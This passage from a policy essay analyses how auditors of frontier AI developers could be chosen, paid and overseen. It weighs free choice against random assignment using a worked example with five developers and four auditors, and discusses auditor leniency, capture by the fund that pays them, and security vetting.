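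Hadfield and Clark recognise this difficulty. For biological weapons, they suggest that an expert group should examine the private regulators' methods and performance instead of waiting for an attack. The group could, for example, give each regulator a model with a known weakness and see whether it finds the weakness. This would answer part of Scholl's objection, but the government would need people who understood the tests as well as the private regulators did. Such people are scarce, which is one of Hadfield and Clark's reasons for using a private market.

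Even if the government noticed a failure, it might punish the auditor too late or too lightly. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. An auditor that earned an extra $2 million a year by being lenient would make that much in less than five months. Governments have also avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few would remain.

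Hadfield and Clark want enough competing regulators to make the threat of losing a licence credible, and want developers to be able to switch easily. But easy switching also lets developers leave a strict regulator. To address this, Fathom proposes clear rules on independence and accreditors who oversee the auditors. This would help more if the accreditors re-examined actual audits than if they only checked that an auditor had the right policies.

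*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government could pay private regulators to do good work. In their model, developers see how capable a regulator is before deciding whether to act safely. Suppose good testing tools cost a regulator $1 million per developer, and the government pays the regulator $5 million for each unsafe developer it catches. Once the regulator buys the tools, developers behave safely, so it catches nobody, loses $1 million per developer and has a reason to stop investing.

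Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour. If the payment is $5 million and good testing tools cost $1 million, a regulator that buys them earns $4 million. One that doesn't buy them keeps the full $5 million unless the government discovers what it missed. The government must discover more than 20% of such failures for good testing to be more profitable. However, the model matches developers with regulators instead of letting them choose, so it doesn't test Scholl's main worry.

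Scholl recognises that random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient IVOs, but says it would also destroy the competition that was supposed to improve IVOs' work. That would be true of a lottery that gave every licensed IVO an equal share of the audits. But an administrator could assign more audits to IVOs whose past work held up under independent review. IVOs would then compete for good reviews instead of developers' approval.

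Scholl's argument is stronger for catastrophic risks, because developers would see which auditors were lenient long before the government saw the consequences. Hadfield and Clark's plan is more promising for harms that are frequent and easy to count, such as car accidents.

### Five developers and four auditors

Suppose five developers each need an audit that covers biological weapons. Four auditors meet the general qualifications and can each do three audits a year, but only two of them employ biologists. Each developer's model has a serious biological fault. An auditor with biologists has an 80% chance of finding it, and one without has a 20% chance. Three of the developers want an easy pass and choose auditors without biologists if they can. The other two want a credible report and choose auditors with biologists.

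| Average number of faults found | Free choice | Random assignment among all four auditors | Random assignment among the two with biologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the three developers that want an easy pass | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| At the two that want a credible report | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| At all five | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Assigning the four auditors at random leads to only slightly more faults being found than letting developers choose, and the two careful developers get worse audits. The other three can no longer choose a weak auditor, but they often get one by chance. Random assignment leads to far more faults being found when it is limited to auditors with biologists.

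These figures probably overstate how well free choice works, because they don't account for the auditors with biologists softening their reports to attract clients. If the pressure to do so lowered those auditors' chance of finding a fault to 60%, auditors would find only 1.8 faults on average under free choice.

A panel of two auditors is fragile, however. If one has a conflict of interest with a developer, only the other can audit that developer. If the regulator suspends one, the other can audit only three developers, which leaves two without a qualified auditor. The regulator may therefore hesitate to suspend a bad auditor, much as governments have hesitated to close large accounting firms.

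The auditors could instead share the work. Kalkar and colleagues would allow several IVOs to form a team, with one taking responsibility for the whole audit. If biology makes up a third of each audit, the biological testing for all five adds up to less work than two full audits. Either of the two auditors with biologists could do all of it, and the other auditors could do the non-biological work. The regulator could then suspend one of those two without leaving any developer unaudited.

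### Practical problems with assigning auditors

A fund can pay for more evaluators, but training them takes time. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the levy on training, shared testing methods and new IVOs. If the fund hired only people who had worked at leading developers, it would strengthen evaluators' existing ties to developers' staff.

Developers also have good reason to worry about showing an unreleased model to an auditor they didn't choose. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body check each IVO's security and staff, and that IVOs work in controlled environments where they can't freely copy data. If the five developers each vetted all four auditors, they would need 20 checks, but a shared process would need only four. An independent arbitrator could settle disputes about access, so that a developer couldn't use security as an excuse to exclude a strict auditor.

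The process must also be fast, because leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. If the administrator takes six weeks to choose an auditor, and testing takes the 20 business days that evaluators often need, choosing and testing will together take about ten weeks. The administrator should therefore vet and choose auditors before the models are ready.

Changing auditors often would waste what they learn about a developer's systems. Suppose an auditor's first audit of a developer costs $1 million and each later one costs $700,000. If the administrator assigns a new auditor every year, every audit costs $1 million. With fixed three-year terms, the average is $800,000. This keeps two-thirds of the possible saving, and the developer still has no say in the auditor's next assignment.

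More seriously, auditors may try to please whoever runs the fund. A fund that assigned and paid for every audit could provide all of a specialist auditor's income, far above the international accounting code's 15% threshold for public-interest clients. Its managers might prefer cheap audits and few disputes with developers, or they might want harsh reports that made the fund look tough.

Kalkar and colleagues would keep the findings from the administrator so they couldn't affect payment or future assignments. But they also want every IVO to publish the overall result, which the administrator could read. A lottery among qualified auditors would give better protection, as long as the administrator couldn't remove an auditor from it without evidence of poor work. A separate body should judge that evidence and re-examine both passes and failures. If it checked only passes, an auditor could avoid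 removal by failing everyone.
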